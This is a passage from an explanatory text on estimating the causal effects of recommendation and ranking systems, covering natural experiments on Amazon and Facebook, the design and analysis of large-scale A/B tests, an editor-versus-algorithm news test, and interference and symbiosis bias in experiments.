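Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used sudden jumps in traffic to study Amazon's recommendations. Their data covered 23 million product-page visits by 2.1 million people between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30% of those visits came from clicks on recommendations, but some of the people who clicked would have found the product anyway. For example, a shopper looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat but might otherwise have searched for one.

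To separate the two kinds of click, Sharma and colleagues looked for days when a product's traffic was at least five times its usual level. They found 4,774 such shocks, affecting 4,126 products. They kept a shock only if visits to the recommended products from searches and other direct routes stayed fairly steady. If a crowd arrives at one product while interest in its neighbours stays the same, any extra clicks on the neighbours must come from the recommendations. The causal click rate is therefore

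ρ = increase in recommendation clicks / increase in visits to the product

Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. On the day of a shock, it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, so the causal rate, ρ, is 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would produce 3 causal clicks, and the other 9 of the usual 12 would have happened anyway. Sharma and colleagues estimated a similar causal rate, about 3%, and found that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have occurred without the recommendations.

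The result depends on the assumption that steady direct traffic indicates steady interest. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, viewers may have become curious about his older books too. If they clicked on recommendations instead of searching, direct traffic could stay flat even though interest had risen. The method would then overestimate how many clicks the recommender caused, and the true share of clicks that would have happened anyway would be higher than 75%.

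A more serious problem is that shock visitors may differ from ordinary shoppers. The method measures the click rate of people who arrive during a shock. If they come for one item and leave, while ordinary shoppers browse, then 3% is too low for ordinary shoppers and 75% is too high. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who respond to shocks are unlikely to be typical.

Sharma and colleagues are somewhat reassured by an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. If recommendations caused a quarter of the 30% of Amazon visits that came through them, the corresponding increase would be about 8%. The agreement is encouraging, but the figures come from different shops, and the 30% covers more kinds of recommendation than the one whose causal share Sharma and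 colleagues estimated.

*Split-door criterion* (2016) extended the idea beyond sudden shocks. Its method searches for periods when visits to a product are statistically independent of direct visits to the product recommended beside it. This finds more natural experiments but still uses direct visits to measure underlying interest.

### Changes to Facebook's ranking

When a platform changes its ranking for everyone at once, no users remain on the old version, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the change.

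*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compares news pages with pages that Facebook was not trying to demote. In February 2021 the company announced that it would test showing less news and civic content, and it expanded the policy over the next two years. Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and about 396,000 posts by 21 other pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages' posts rose by 78%.

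Their method, difference-in-differences, divides the proportional change for news by the proportional change for the other pages. Here that is 0.22/1.78, or 0.12, which would mean that the policy reduced reactions to news posts by 88%. The calculation assumes that, without the policy, reactions to both kinds of page would have changed at the same rate. A statistical test detected no difference between the trends before 2021, which supports the assumption but does not guarantee that they would have remained similar afterwards.

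A loss of interest in news after the 2020 election would break the assumption, because it would affect news pages but not Walmart's. Talaga and colleagues point out that visits to news organisations' own websites remained fairly stable and that other social networks saw no similar decline. Some of the other pages' gains may also have come from the policy itself, because Facebook has to show something else when it shows less news. Those gains would then overstate how well news pages would have done without the policy, and the 88% figure would be too high. But the 78% fall in reactions to news does not depend on that comparison, and it is hard to explain without a large change in ranking.

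The study is less informative about individual changes. Facebook and Meta made 399 relevant policy announcements in about nine years, roughly one every eight days, so almost any break in the data will be close to one. Talaga and colleagues therefore interpret each estimate as the combined effect of all the changes around that time. After Meta ended the policy, average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193, as one would expect if the policy had suppressed them. But their best estimate for the start of this rise is 9 December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement and a month after a presidential election, so political events may explain part of the increase.

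In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) estimated the effects of three ranking changes by using past data, rather than a comparison group, to predict what would have happened without them. They asked 1,115 Facebook users which pages and groups they followed and collected 193 million posts from a sample of those sources. For each change, they fitted a statistical model to the earlier trend and seasonal pattern and projected both forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and what happened.

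The largest gap followed the January 2018 update, which favoured posts that started conversations. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the projection over the first year and 22.1% above it over four years, but the volume of political posts barely changed. After the 2021 policy, the volume of political posts was about half a per cent below the projection, and their share did not change significantly.

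This tiny effect can be reconciled with the 78% fall in reactions because the two studies measured different things. Zaman and colleagues counted what pages posted, not what Facebook displayed. Talaga and colleagues also found that news organisations kept posting at a fairly steady rate. The results fit together if publishers kept producing news and Facebook showed it to fewer people. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the update filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cannot show this directly.

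The projection is credible only if nothing else disturbed the trend. That is less likely over a longer period, and the four years after January 2018 included a pandemic, a presidential election and the start of the 2021 policy. Zaman and colleagues describe their results as evidence of direction rather than precise estimates.

### When observational estimates come close

Some observational estimates do match experimental ones. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a new Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random set of devices in December 2022. Other users could turn it on themselves, and 4.5% of the devices in the observational sample had it on. The researchers estimated the feature's effect on the outcome it was designed to change and on a general measure of device performance.

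For general performance, the estimates from all five adjustment methods were close enough to the experimental result that the differences could be due to chance. None of the methods came that close for the targeted outcome. The experiment showed a 43% fall in the probability of that outcome, while the best observational estimate was a 54% fall. The people, feature and methods were the same in both cases, so a method that works for one outcome may not work for another.

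To get their successful estimates, Young and Dillon first removed the 32% of devices whose estimated probability of having the feature was too close to 0 or 1, which restored overlap but meant the estimates no longer covered every user. They also compared many prediction models and tuned them on separate data. With the worst models, adjustment did no better than the raw comparison.

The researchers suspect that the targeted outcome depended on something Microsoft had not recorded. The available characteristics explained about 13% of the variation in general performance, but among devices with the feature, those characteristics predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing. An analyst can run this check without an experiment. A poor result is a reason for caution, while a good result is weaker evidence because the data may still omit a confounder.

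Sensitivity analysis, another common check, was misleading here. It estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reduce an estimate to zero. For general performance, where the estimate was right, the confounder would have had to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both adoption and outcome, compared with about 75% for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong. The targeted effect was so large that even a heavily biased estimate stayed far from zero. The check could therefore support the claim that the feature reduced the targeted outcome, but not that the reduction was 54%.

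Adjustment is most credible when the analyst has a record of what drove exposure and can find similar people who were not exposed. If these conditions hold only roughly, an observational estimate may still establish the direction of a large effect. The Twitter comparisons show that relying on such an estimate is risky for smaller effects when users choose their own exposure.

A natural experiment requires an event that is unrelated to other causes of the outcome, and a comparison that shows what would have happened without the event. Researchers can test a method by applying it to a date when nothing changed. If they find an effect for that date, the method's other estimates are suspect.

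A platform that runs many experiments can also use them to calibrate its observational estimates. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) used 2,226 ad experiments at Meta to model how a campaign's true effect relates to summary figures that are also available for campaigns without an experiment. The model can then predict those campaigns' effects. Its predictions hold only while that relationship stays the same, so the platform has to keep running new experiments to check it.

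## How platforms run randomised tests at scale

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the testing practices of 15 online platforms. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 randomised tests a year, and a typical test lasts three days to three months. Nobody could set up that many tests by hand, so companies have built software that assigns users to groups, records what they saw and calculates the results.

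Companies test so much partly because people are poor at guessing which changes will help. Kohavi (2012), in a talk about testing at Microsoft, described how Greg Linden at Amazon proposed recommending products based on what was in a shopper's cart. The most senior person involved wanted to stop the project because recommendations might distract people about to pay. Amazon ran a simple test anyway, and the feature was a great success. At Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, a third made no detectable difference and a third made it worse.

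### Writing the plan

Suppose engineers at a video service want its ranking to give more weight to the chance that a user will finish a video. They hypothesise that this will make users watch more. They choose average daily viewing time as the primary metric and decide that a 1% increase is the smallest worth detecting. They also choose guardrails, which are metrics that must not get worse, such as how often people hide videos and how quickly the app loads. They record all this in a dated plan before the test starts.

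The engineers then check that the new ranking works at all. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta can replay copies of real requests through an isolated part of the recommendation system. Meta replays billions of requests a day this way, using less than 1% of the corresponding serving capacity. A replay can reveal a crash or a slow response, but it can't show how people will react, because no user sees the results.

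### How many users a test needs

Viewing time differs between users by far more than a small ranking change could shift it. If viewing time has a standard deviation of σ across users and each of the two groups contains n users, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.

At the conventional 5% level, an analyst declares an effect when the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the change does nothing, this happens 5% of the time. The team also wants a good chance of detecting a real effect, δ. That chance is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. To reach it, δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre 80% of the time. So

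δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Writing d for δ/σ, the effect in standard deviations, and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 users per group. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the effects on affective polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, requires about 17,800 per group. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of users needed.

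If people on the video service watch for 30 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a 1% increase is 0.3 minutes, or 0.0075 standard deviations. Detecting that increase takes about 284,000 users per group. Detecting a 0.1% increase would take about 28 million per group, more than most services have. Effects that small can still matter commercially. Kohavi reports that a 0.1% change in revenue per user at Microsoft's search engine Bing was worth $1 million a year.

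The rule assumes two equal groups. Cautious teams often give a change to 1% of users and compare them with everyone else, but the small group limits the precision. With the same total number of users, a 1% test has about 25 times the variance of an even split, so it needs about 25 times as many users to be equally precise.

Data from before the test can reduce the number. Much of the variation in viewing time comes from lasting differences between people, and the service already knows who watches a lot. Let X be a user's viewing time in the weeks before the test and Y her viewing time during it. The analyst replaces Y with

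Y − θ(X − average X)

where θ is the slope of a regression of Y on X. If θ is 0.7 and a user had been watching 20 minutes a day more than average, the adjustment subtracts 14 minutes from her result. Since chance decides the groups, X has the same expected average in both, and the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. It multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. With a correlation of 0.7, the video test needs 145,000 users per group instead of 284,000, and the 17,800 for an effect of 0.03 falls to about 9,100.

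This method is called CUPED, for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data". Spotify's *What is an Experimentation Platform?* describes a version that fits a fuller regression to gain more precision. None of these versions helps with new users, who have no history. The adjustment must leave out anything measured after assignment, because the change being tested may have affected it.

Teams can further reduce the number of users a test needs by comparing only those whose feeds the change would alter. If the new ranking alters the feeds of only one user in ten, the average effect across everyone is a tenth of the effect on those users, and under the rule the test needs 100 times as many people. Leaving out the unaffected users cuts that total tenfold. To identify them, the service has to compute both rankings for people in both groups, since a control user's log doesn't show what the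 new ranking would have given her.

### Assigning users and sharing them

The engineers must also decide what to randomise. For a ranking change they usually choose users, because switching a person between the old and new feeds from day to day wouldn't show the effect of prolonged exposure to either. Other changes require different units. *AIGP* (2026) describes a test of automated pricing that assigned each of about 200,000 products to one pricing policy for the whole test. When users affect one another, a platform may have to assign whole groups of them together.

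Platforms normally assign users to test groups with a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The platform joins the user's identifier to a label unique to the test, called a salt, then hashes the combined text and converts the output into a bucket number from 0 to 999. Users in buckets 0 to 99 might get the new ranking and those in buckets 100 to 199 the old one, as a control group, while everyone else is left out of the test. Each user gets the same version on every visit without the platform having to look them up in a list.

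Each test has its own salt, so assignment in one test is unrelated to assignment in another. Without the salt, the people in bucket 37 of one test would be in bucket 37 of every test. Two tests could then give their changes to exactly the same people, and nobody could tell which change had caused a difference.

This allows tests to share users. Suppose the video service is also testing larger thumbnails, which add two minutes of viewing. Half of the users with the new ranking have the larger thumbnails, and so do half of those with the old one, so the thumbnails add one minute to both averages and don't affect the difference between them. The thumbnails still cancel out if the two changes interact, but the result is harder to use. If the new ranking helps only people with small thumbnails, the test measures its average effect across both sizes, which is wrong for whichever size the service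 ends up using.

Platforms organise tests in layers. At Bing in 2012, tests in the same area of the product, such as advertising, ran on separate users, while tests in different areas could share users. Bing was running more than 50 tests at once, and a visitor was typically in about ten of them. Engineers assumed that tests in different areas didn't interact, then checked pairs of tests statistically for interactions. Meta's advertising business now runs thousands of tests at once, according to two of its engineers, Lees and Martin Montull (2025).

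Sharing users between tests is harder when the tests involve the same part of a product. At Spotify, 58 teams ran 520 tests on the mobile home screen in a single year. If each test had lasted two weeks, about 20 would have been running at any time, and assigning each user to only one test would have left each test with about 5% of users. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) studies how to divide limited traffic between tests.

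Airbnb reserves some of its users for a method that needs less traffic than an ordinary A/B test. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes how the site runs both the old and new rankings for each search and merges the results into one list. Analysts can then see which ranking supplied the results that people chose. Each person in effect compares the two rankings, so differences between people matter much less. But since everyone in the test sees a blend, the method can't show whether either ranking alone would bring people back more often.

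### Starting the test

A team can check its testing system with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. The groups should be the planned sizes, the recorded data should match the company's other records, and only about 5% of such tests should show a significant difference. If far more do, the software is miscalculating the uncertainty or the groups differ in some way.

Kohavi recommends starting the real test by giving the change to 0.1% of users, then looking for serious problems and increasing the share in steps. Small groups are enough at first because large harms are easy to detect. Detecting a 10% fall in a metric takes only a ten-thousandth as many users as detecting a 0.1% fall.

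Changing the shares during a test can mislead the analyst. Suppose the video service gives the new ranking to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The ranking has no effect on viewing time, but everyone watches for 30 minutes on Friday and 40 on Saturday. Almost all the data for the new ranking come from Saturday, so pooling the two days gives an average of 39.8 minutes for the new ranking and 33.4 for the old. To avoid this error, the analyst has to compare users within each day or start counting once the shares are fixed.

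Software should also check the group sizes. If a million users enter an even split, a division of 502,000 to 498,000 would occur by chance in only about one test in 16,000. A fault is more likely. For instance, the new version may crash on old phones before the service can record that the user saw it. The users who remain in that group would then have newer phones than the control group, which reintroduces confounding. When Uber reviewed its testing in early 2020, it found that a large share of experiments had fatal problems and that many had to be rerun, so it rebuilt its platform.

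An ordinary engagement log contains the user, the item, the time and the response. Analysing a test takes several further records.

| Record | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Each user's group, the salt, and the share of users in each group over time | Analysts pool periods with different shares |
| Exposure | When each user first reached the part of the service under test | Users whom the change could not affect dilute the result |
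| Model version | Which trained model ranked each feed | A bug or a retrained model looks like an effect of the change |
| Plan | The metrics, sample size and decision rule, with a date | The team picks whichever metric came out well |

### Stopping and counting false positives

Dashboards update constantly, so a team hoping for good news will be tempted to stop a test as soon as the result becomes significant. This makes false positives more likely, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. If the change has no effect and the team checks at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, it will see a significant difference at least once about 19% of the time.

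One remedy is to fix the number of users in advance and ignore the primary metric until the end. Another is a group sequential test, which Spotify uses, where the team plans its checks and applies a stricter threshold than usual at each one. With ten checks, requiring significance at about the 1% level every time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Netflix has worked on confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever the team decides to stop. Group sequential tests and confidence sequences need more users than a single final test if the team never stops early, but they let the team end a harmful test quickly.

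Testing many metrics creates a similar problem. With 20 independent metrics and a change that affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of metrics, so each of the 20 has to pass at 0.25%. This brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%, but the experiment then needs nearly twice as many users to keep the same power for each metric.

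If a team will launch a change when any of several success metrics improves, those metrics need a correction for multiple comparisons, because each one is another chance to launch something useless. Guardrail metrics don't need the correction. A change has to pass all of them, so adding one can't make a mistaken launch more likely, but it can make good changes more likely to fail. If a test has an 80% chance of confirming that a harmless change passes each of five independent guardrails, the change will pass all five only 33% of the time. Teams therefore need more statistical power for each guardrail as they add more of them.

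Even careful tests produce some false successes when few ideas work. If a platform runs 1,000 tests, 100 of them might involve a real improvement and the rest no effect. With 80% power, the platform detects 80 of the improvements. With a 5% false positive rate, 45 of the 900 tests with no effect also show a difference by chance. About half of those, 22 or 23, look like improvements, so over a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

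The real successes also look bigger than they are, because an effect is more likely to be statistically significant when chance has inflated the measurement. On average, significant results overstate the true effect by about an eighth when a test has 80% power, and are more than double the true effect when it has 20% power. Repeating an important test on new users gives a fairer estimate.

### Deciding what to launch

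Spotify's *Beyond Winning* explains how the company interprets a finished test. If a success metric improves and nothing gets worse, the team should launch. If a metric deteriorates, the team should stop and revise the change. A neutral result counts as informative only if the test had enough statistical power on every metric. By this standard, 64% of Spotify's tests yielded a usable answer. The other 36% had technical faults, ended early or had too little data.

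In the two Spotify divisions that run about 80% of the company's tests, only about 12% of tests found an improvement. In August 2026 Spotify reported that it rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect a deterioration. The company sells its testing software to others, so it has an interest in presenting failed tests as valuable. Still, its low success rate fits Kohavi's older figures. Spotify offers the plausible explanation that, after years of improvements to a mature product, most changes are more likely to do harm than good.

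Teams often want to launch a change with a neutral test result because it simplifies the code or prepares for later work. A change with no detectable effect may still do slight harm, and the harm from many such launches can add up. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central board set a limit on acceptable losses and block changes whose expected loss is too high. A noisier test gives a higher expected loss for the same estimate, so a team couldn't get a risky change through by running a test too small to detect the harm.

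AI agents can now handle parts of this process. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which an agent reads the results of recommender tests and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. The system automatically blocks a change if the test shows severe deterioration, and sends it to a person for review if the deterioration is moderate. Replacing users with language models is more difficult. Spotify noted in August 2026 that a model's predictions can stand in for human responses only if we assume that the two match, which randomisation does not guarantee.

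Platforms rarely base a launch decision on the statistical result alone. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised agreed that these decisions also depend on costs and benefits outside the metrics.

### Choosing what to measure

A team can measure a change's effect on viewing time perfectly and still make a bad decision. If the video service's new ranking favours serials whose episodes end on cliffhangers, people may watch more and regret it. The team would still launch the change, because its plan defines success as more viewing.

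Bing had a clear case of this. A bug in one test gave users very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts looked more useful by comparison. Kohavi and his colleagues split the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × users per month

Randomisation keeps the number of users about equal in the two groups. More queries per session can mean that people are struggling, so the preferred measure was sessions per user, which should rise when people find the service useful enough to return.

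In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that many industry experts had found negative correlations between the quality of posts and predicted engagement. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg as saying that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they dislike them. Short tests can also mislead. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and grown. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that such reversals are rare, though changes to content quality are among the exceptions.

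Return visits are a better sign of value than clicks, but people also return out of habit. Surveys measure value more directly, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe asked users about individual items. Because platforms choose respondents at random, the answers depend less than likes do on a small number of very active users.

The video app Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen (Li, He and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, 2026). The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on it in fewer than 2% of those, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take 17,800 answers per group, which would require at least 178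 million views per group. Academic projects have similar trouble on a much smaller scale. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that a research news service had very low engagement with its weekly surveys and that its team was considering paying people to respond.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. If 60% of viewers are satisfied but satisfied viewers are twice as likely to respond, the survey will show 75% satisfaction. This bias would affect both groups in a test equally unless the change being tested influenced who responds, which it may. Kuaishou asks people to rate a video only after they have watched seven seconds or half of it. If a new ranking led people to abandon bad videos sooner, fewer bad videos would get rated and measured satisfaction would rise, even if the feed were no better.

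Models can predict missing survey answers only roughly. At one platform, predictions correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ranking changes rarely affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical test to detect. A neutral result on these measures is therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless.

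### An editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) analyses a rare published example, a test at a German news site with more than 20 million visitors a month. The test ran for over 20 weeks from December 2017. An editor normally chose the order of about 80 articles on the site's homepage.

The test changed only the fourth position, which attracted about 3% of clicks. The control condition kept the editor's choice there, while the other used an algorithm to pick an article from lower on the page, typically moving it up by ten places. The algorithm estimated which topic each reader was most likely to click on by combining that reader's past clicks with what everyone was reading that day. For a reader with no history, it relied entirely on the general trend.

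The site randomised sessions rather than people, so a regular reader saw both versions many times. A new session began after 30 minutes without activity or when the reader returned to the homepage. Across 154.6 million sessions, readers clicked the fourth position an average of 2.8 times per 100 sessions.

Across all sessions, the algorithm's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. By the sample-size rule, detecting a difference this small takes about 6 million sessions per condition. When Claussen and colleagues instead compared each reader's sessions only with that reader's other sessions, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more clicks.

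The two results differ mainly because they cover different readers. The second comparison can't use anyone who came only once, and it drops about 17 million sessions. Both figures can be right only if the algorithm lost roughly 1.1 clicks per 100 dropped sessions. That is plausible, since the study elsewhere estimates a loss of 0.8 for readers with no earlier visits.

The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits, and the algorithm began to do better at around five. For readers with 50 visits, the algorithm raised clicks by 18.5%, and further visits added little. Personal data probably explain much of this pattern, but the researchers didn't randomise how often people visited, and frequent readers may also have tastes that are easier to predict.

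A programming error provided a further test in the first six days of January 2018, when the software looked for personal data under the wrong year and so received no updates. The algorithm's clicks fell to about 11% below the editor's, and the losses were smaller among readers with a longer history. A general drop in holiday reading can't explain the result, because the editor's page remained as a comparison. An unusual news week could still be the cause, since Claussen and colleagues found that the algorithm did worse on days with surprising news, such as political resignations.

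Personalisation also narrowed what people read in that position. The researchers measured this by squaring the share of a reader's clicks that went to each topic and adding the squares. Someone who divides her clicks equally between politics and sport scores 0.5, while someone who splits them 80 to 20 scores 0.68. The algorithm raised the score for the fourth position by about 6%. Claussen and colleagues describe this as leading readers into a "rabbit hole", but the increase partly reflects the narrower choice of articles that the algorithm showed in that position.

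The financial case depends on which comparison one uses. Claussen and colleagues estimate that automating the whole homepage would bring in about $18,000 a month, well above the $7,200 cost of a data scientist. That estimate applies the gain of almost 4% among returning readers to every click on the site. The plain comparison suggests that clicks on the fourth position would have fallen by about 1% if the algorithm had filled it for everyone. It makes more sense for the editor to choose for new readers and the algorithm for regular ones. In the version published in *Management Science*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination could increase clicks by up to 13%.

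The researchers registered the study in June 2019, more than a year after the test ended, in an entry titled *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019). The entry lists clicks as the only primary outcome, but a registration that late can't show which analyses they had planned beforehand. The test also collected no reader opinions of the articles, so it can't show whether those who clicked more were better informed or more satisfied.

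## When users, creators and algorithms affect one another

Interference between users can make an ordinary A/B test underestimate the effect of a launch. Suppose a new ranking on a video service makes people share more, and each user who gets it watches 2 more minutes a day. Friends' sharing adds as much as 1 more minute for any user, in proportion to how many of those friends have the new ranking. Launching it to everyone would therefore add 3 minutes. In a test on a random half of users, about half of everyone's friends have it, so the treatment group gains 2.5 minutes and the control group gains 0.5. The measured difference is 2 minutes, a third less than the global treatment effect. Adding users to the test wouldn't help, because the control group's extra half-minute isn't random error.

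Interference can also make a test overestimate an effect, or even make the worse of two algorithms look better. The kind of error depends on whether people pass content to one another, items compete for space, or the algorithms learn from the same log.

### Friends, followers and creators

Some features are useful only if other people have them too. If a platform gives a feature that needs two people to a random 1% of users, a user who gets it and has 100 friends can use it with one of them on average. In *Network experimentation at scale*, Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out that such a small test may greatly underestimate the feature's value after launch.

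Effects on creators are even harder to measure. A feed test usually assigns viewers to different rankings, but the company may also want to know whether a ranking encourages creators to post. Su and Yan (2026) explain the difficulty at LinkedIn in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*. When viewers are assigned individually, every creator's audience is about half treatment and half control. All creators therefore receive much the same mixture of feedback, and comparing them will show no difference, whatever the true effect.

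Facebook ran into this problem with Stories, its short-lived posts. The company tested a new reply design that replaced a row of emojis with a single thumbs-up or heart, which users had to tap to see the rest. In earlier tests on individual users, viewers with the new design sent more text replies and fewer emojis, and Facebook detected no effect on creators. It then ran a two-week test in which it assigned some users individually and others in clusters of people who often interacted through Stories.

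In the clustered part of the test, emoji replies fell by 23.8% and text replies rose by 11.1%, so there were far fewer replies overall. The number of people posting stories each day fell by 0.25%, and the number who got any response fell by 1.2%. The individually assigned part again showed no significant effect on creators. Only about 40% of the links between users lay inside clusters, so many creators in the clustered part were getting replies from users in both groups, and the full effect on them was probably larger than the measured one.

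### Competition for limited places

Testing a boost on 1% of new posts will exaggerate how much a typical post would gain if the platform launched the boost for all of them. In the test, the boosted posts move ahead of the other 99%, but after a launch they would mostly compete with one another.

The error can account for the entire measured effect. Suppose 100 sellers each make 10 sales a day, and a shop gives half of them a badge that attracts buyers. Sellers with the badge now make 12 sales a day and the others make 8, so the test shows a gain of 4. But if the badge only moves sales from one seller to another, giving it to everyone would leave them all with 10.

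Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2025), in *Prioritized Ranking Experimental Design Using Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Platforms*, simulated a price rise using Expedia's hotel search data. Raising every hotel's price reduced the share of searches that ended in a booking by 5 percentage points. An ordinary test that raised prices for some hotels and compared them with the rest gave an average estimate of 9.1 points. It overestimated the effect because some customers switched to the hotels whose prices stayed the same, which they couldn't do if all the prices rose.

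Competition can also bias tests that assign users to treatment and control groups. Karrer and colleagues give the example of a food-delivery service where a change makes people order faster. The treatment group then takes drivers away from the control group, which makes the change look better than it is. Videos and articles don't run out as drivers do, so on a feed the competition is mainly between creators or sellers for viewers' attention.

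### Learning from a shared log

Interference can arise even if users never interact, because most platforms retrain their recommenders during a test and usually train both versions on data from all users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

Suppose 20% of what people read on a news app is recent, and a new algorithm that boosts recent articles would raise this to 30% if everyone had it. Engineers give it to half of the users and retrain both algorithms every day on data from all users. Users with the new algorithm see many recent articles, and their clicks show which ones are popular. The old algorithm learns from those clicks and recommends the same articles to its own users, whose share of recent reading rises to 24%. The new algorithm has less data on recent articles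 than it would if everyone had it, so its users reach only 29%. The measured effect is 5 points, half the true effect of 10.

Brennan and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Leaving aside the size of the catalogue, the outcome for user i is

Yᵢ = β(zᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if user i has the new algorithm and 0 if she has the old one, and β is what her algorithm achieves without other people's data. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much user j's behaviour informs user i's recommendations, and γ(a, b) is how much algorithm a gains from data produced under algorithm b. If each user's weights add up to 1, a test on half of the users has a bias of

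½[γ(1,0) − γ(1,1)] − ½[γ(0,1) − γ(0,0)]

The first term is the change that mixing the data causes in the treatment group, which is −1 point in the news example. The second is the change it causes in the control group, which is 4 points. The bias is −1 − 4, or −5 points.

Brennan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, looked for this effect in a test on a large commercial recommender. The test randomly assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and the treatment boosted recently published content. Users in control countries also moved towards recent content, although their algorithm's settings had not changed. The shift was larger in control countries whose users had previously engaged with much the same content as users in treated countries. In treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference, so the interference seems to have run mainly in one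 direction, as in the news example.

One would expect this pattern if data from the treated countries had changed recommendations elsewhere. But it is a correlation across countries. Countries that share a lot of content with others will tend to have high exposure whichever countries are treated, and they may differ in other ways. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is not fully rigorous.

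Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report similar evidence from the gaming platform Roblox. Tests before each of two launches of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Changes to the ranking algorithm also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao suggest that the new versions had been tested on data shaped mostly by the old ones, and that creators redesigned their thumbnails only once the new format was widespread. They give no figures, and an analysis after a launch has no simultaneous control group, so other changes may have contributed.

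### How a test can pick the wrong winner

Pooled data can also make the worse algorithm look better. This can happen when the algorithms differ in how they explore, that is, how they show items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. Such a reversal would mislead a company that only wants to know which algorithm is better, even though halving the effect may not matter to it.

Imagine a service with two videos, one that pleases 80% of viewers and one that pleases 20%. A greedy algorithm shows each video once, then always shows whichever has the higher average rating. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the first viewer of the good video dislikes it and the first viewer of the poor one likes it. The algorithm then shows the poor video forever, because the good video's average stays at zero and the poor video's average can never fall that low. This leaves satisfaction 60 points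 lower than it could be, so the average loss is at least 2.4 points (4% of 60).

A second algorithm does the same but picks a video at random 1% of the time, so it eventually discovers the good video. After that it loses only about 0.3 points, because its random picks give one user in 200 the poor video. If each algorithm ran alone, the exploring one would do better by more than 2 points. In a long test with pooled data, however, the greedy algorithm learns from the other's random picks and soon loses almost nothing. The exploring algorithm still loses its 0.3 points, so the greedy one scores higher in the test.

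*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) shows such a reversal in a simulation. Five learning methods chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. When the methods shared data, the greedy ones were among the best, and one that made 5% of its choices at random came last. When each method learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling came first and the method with random choices came second. Thompson sampling picks each item with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far.

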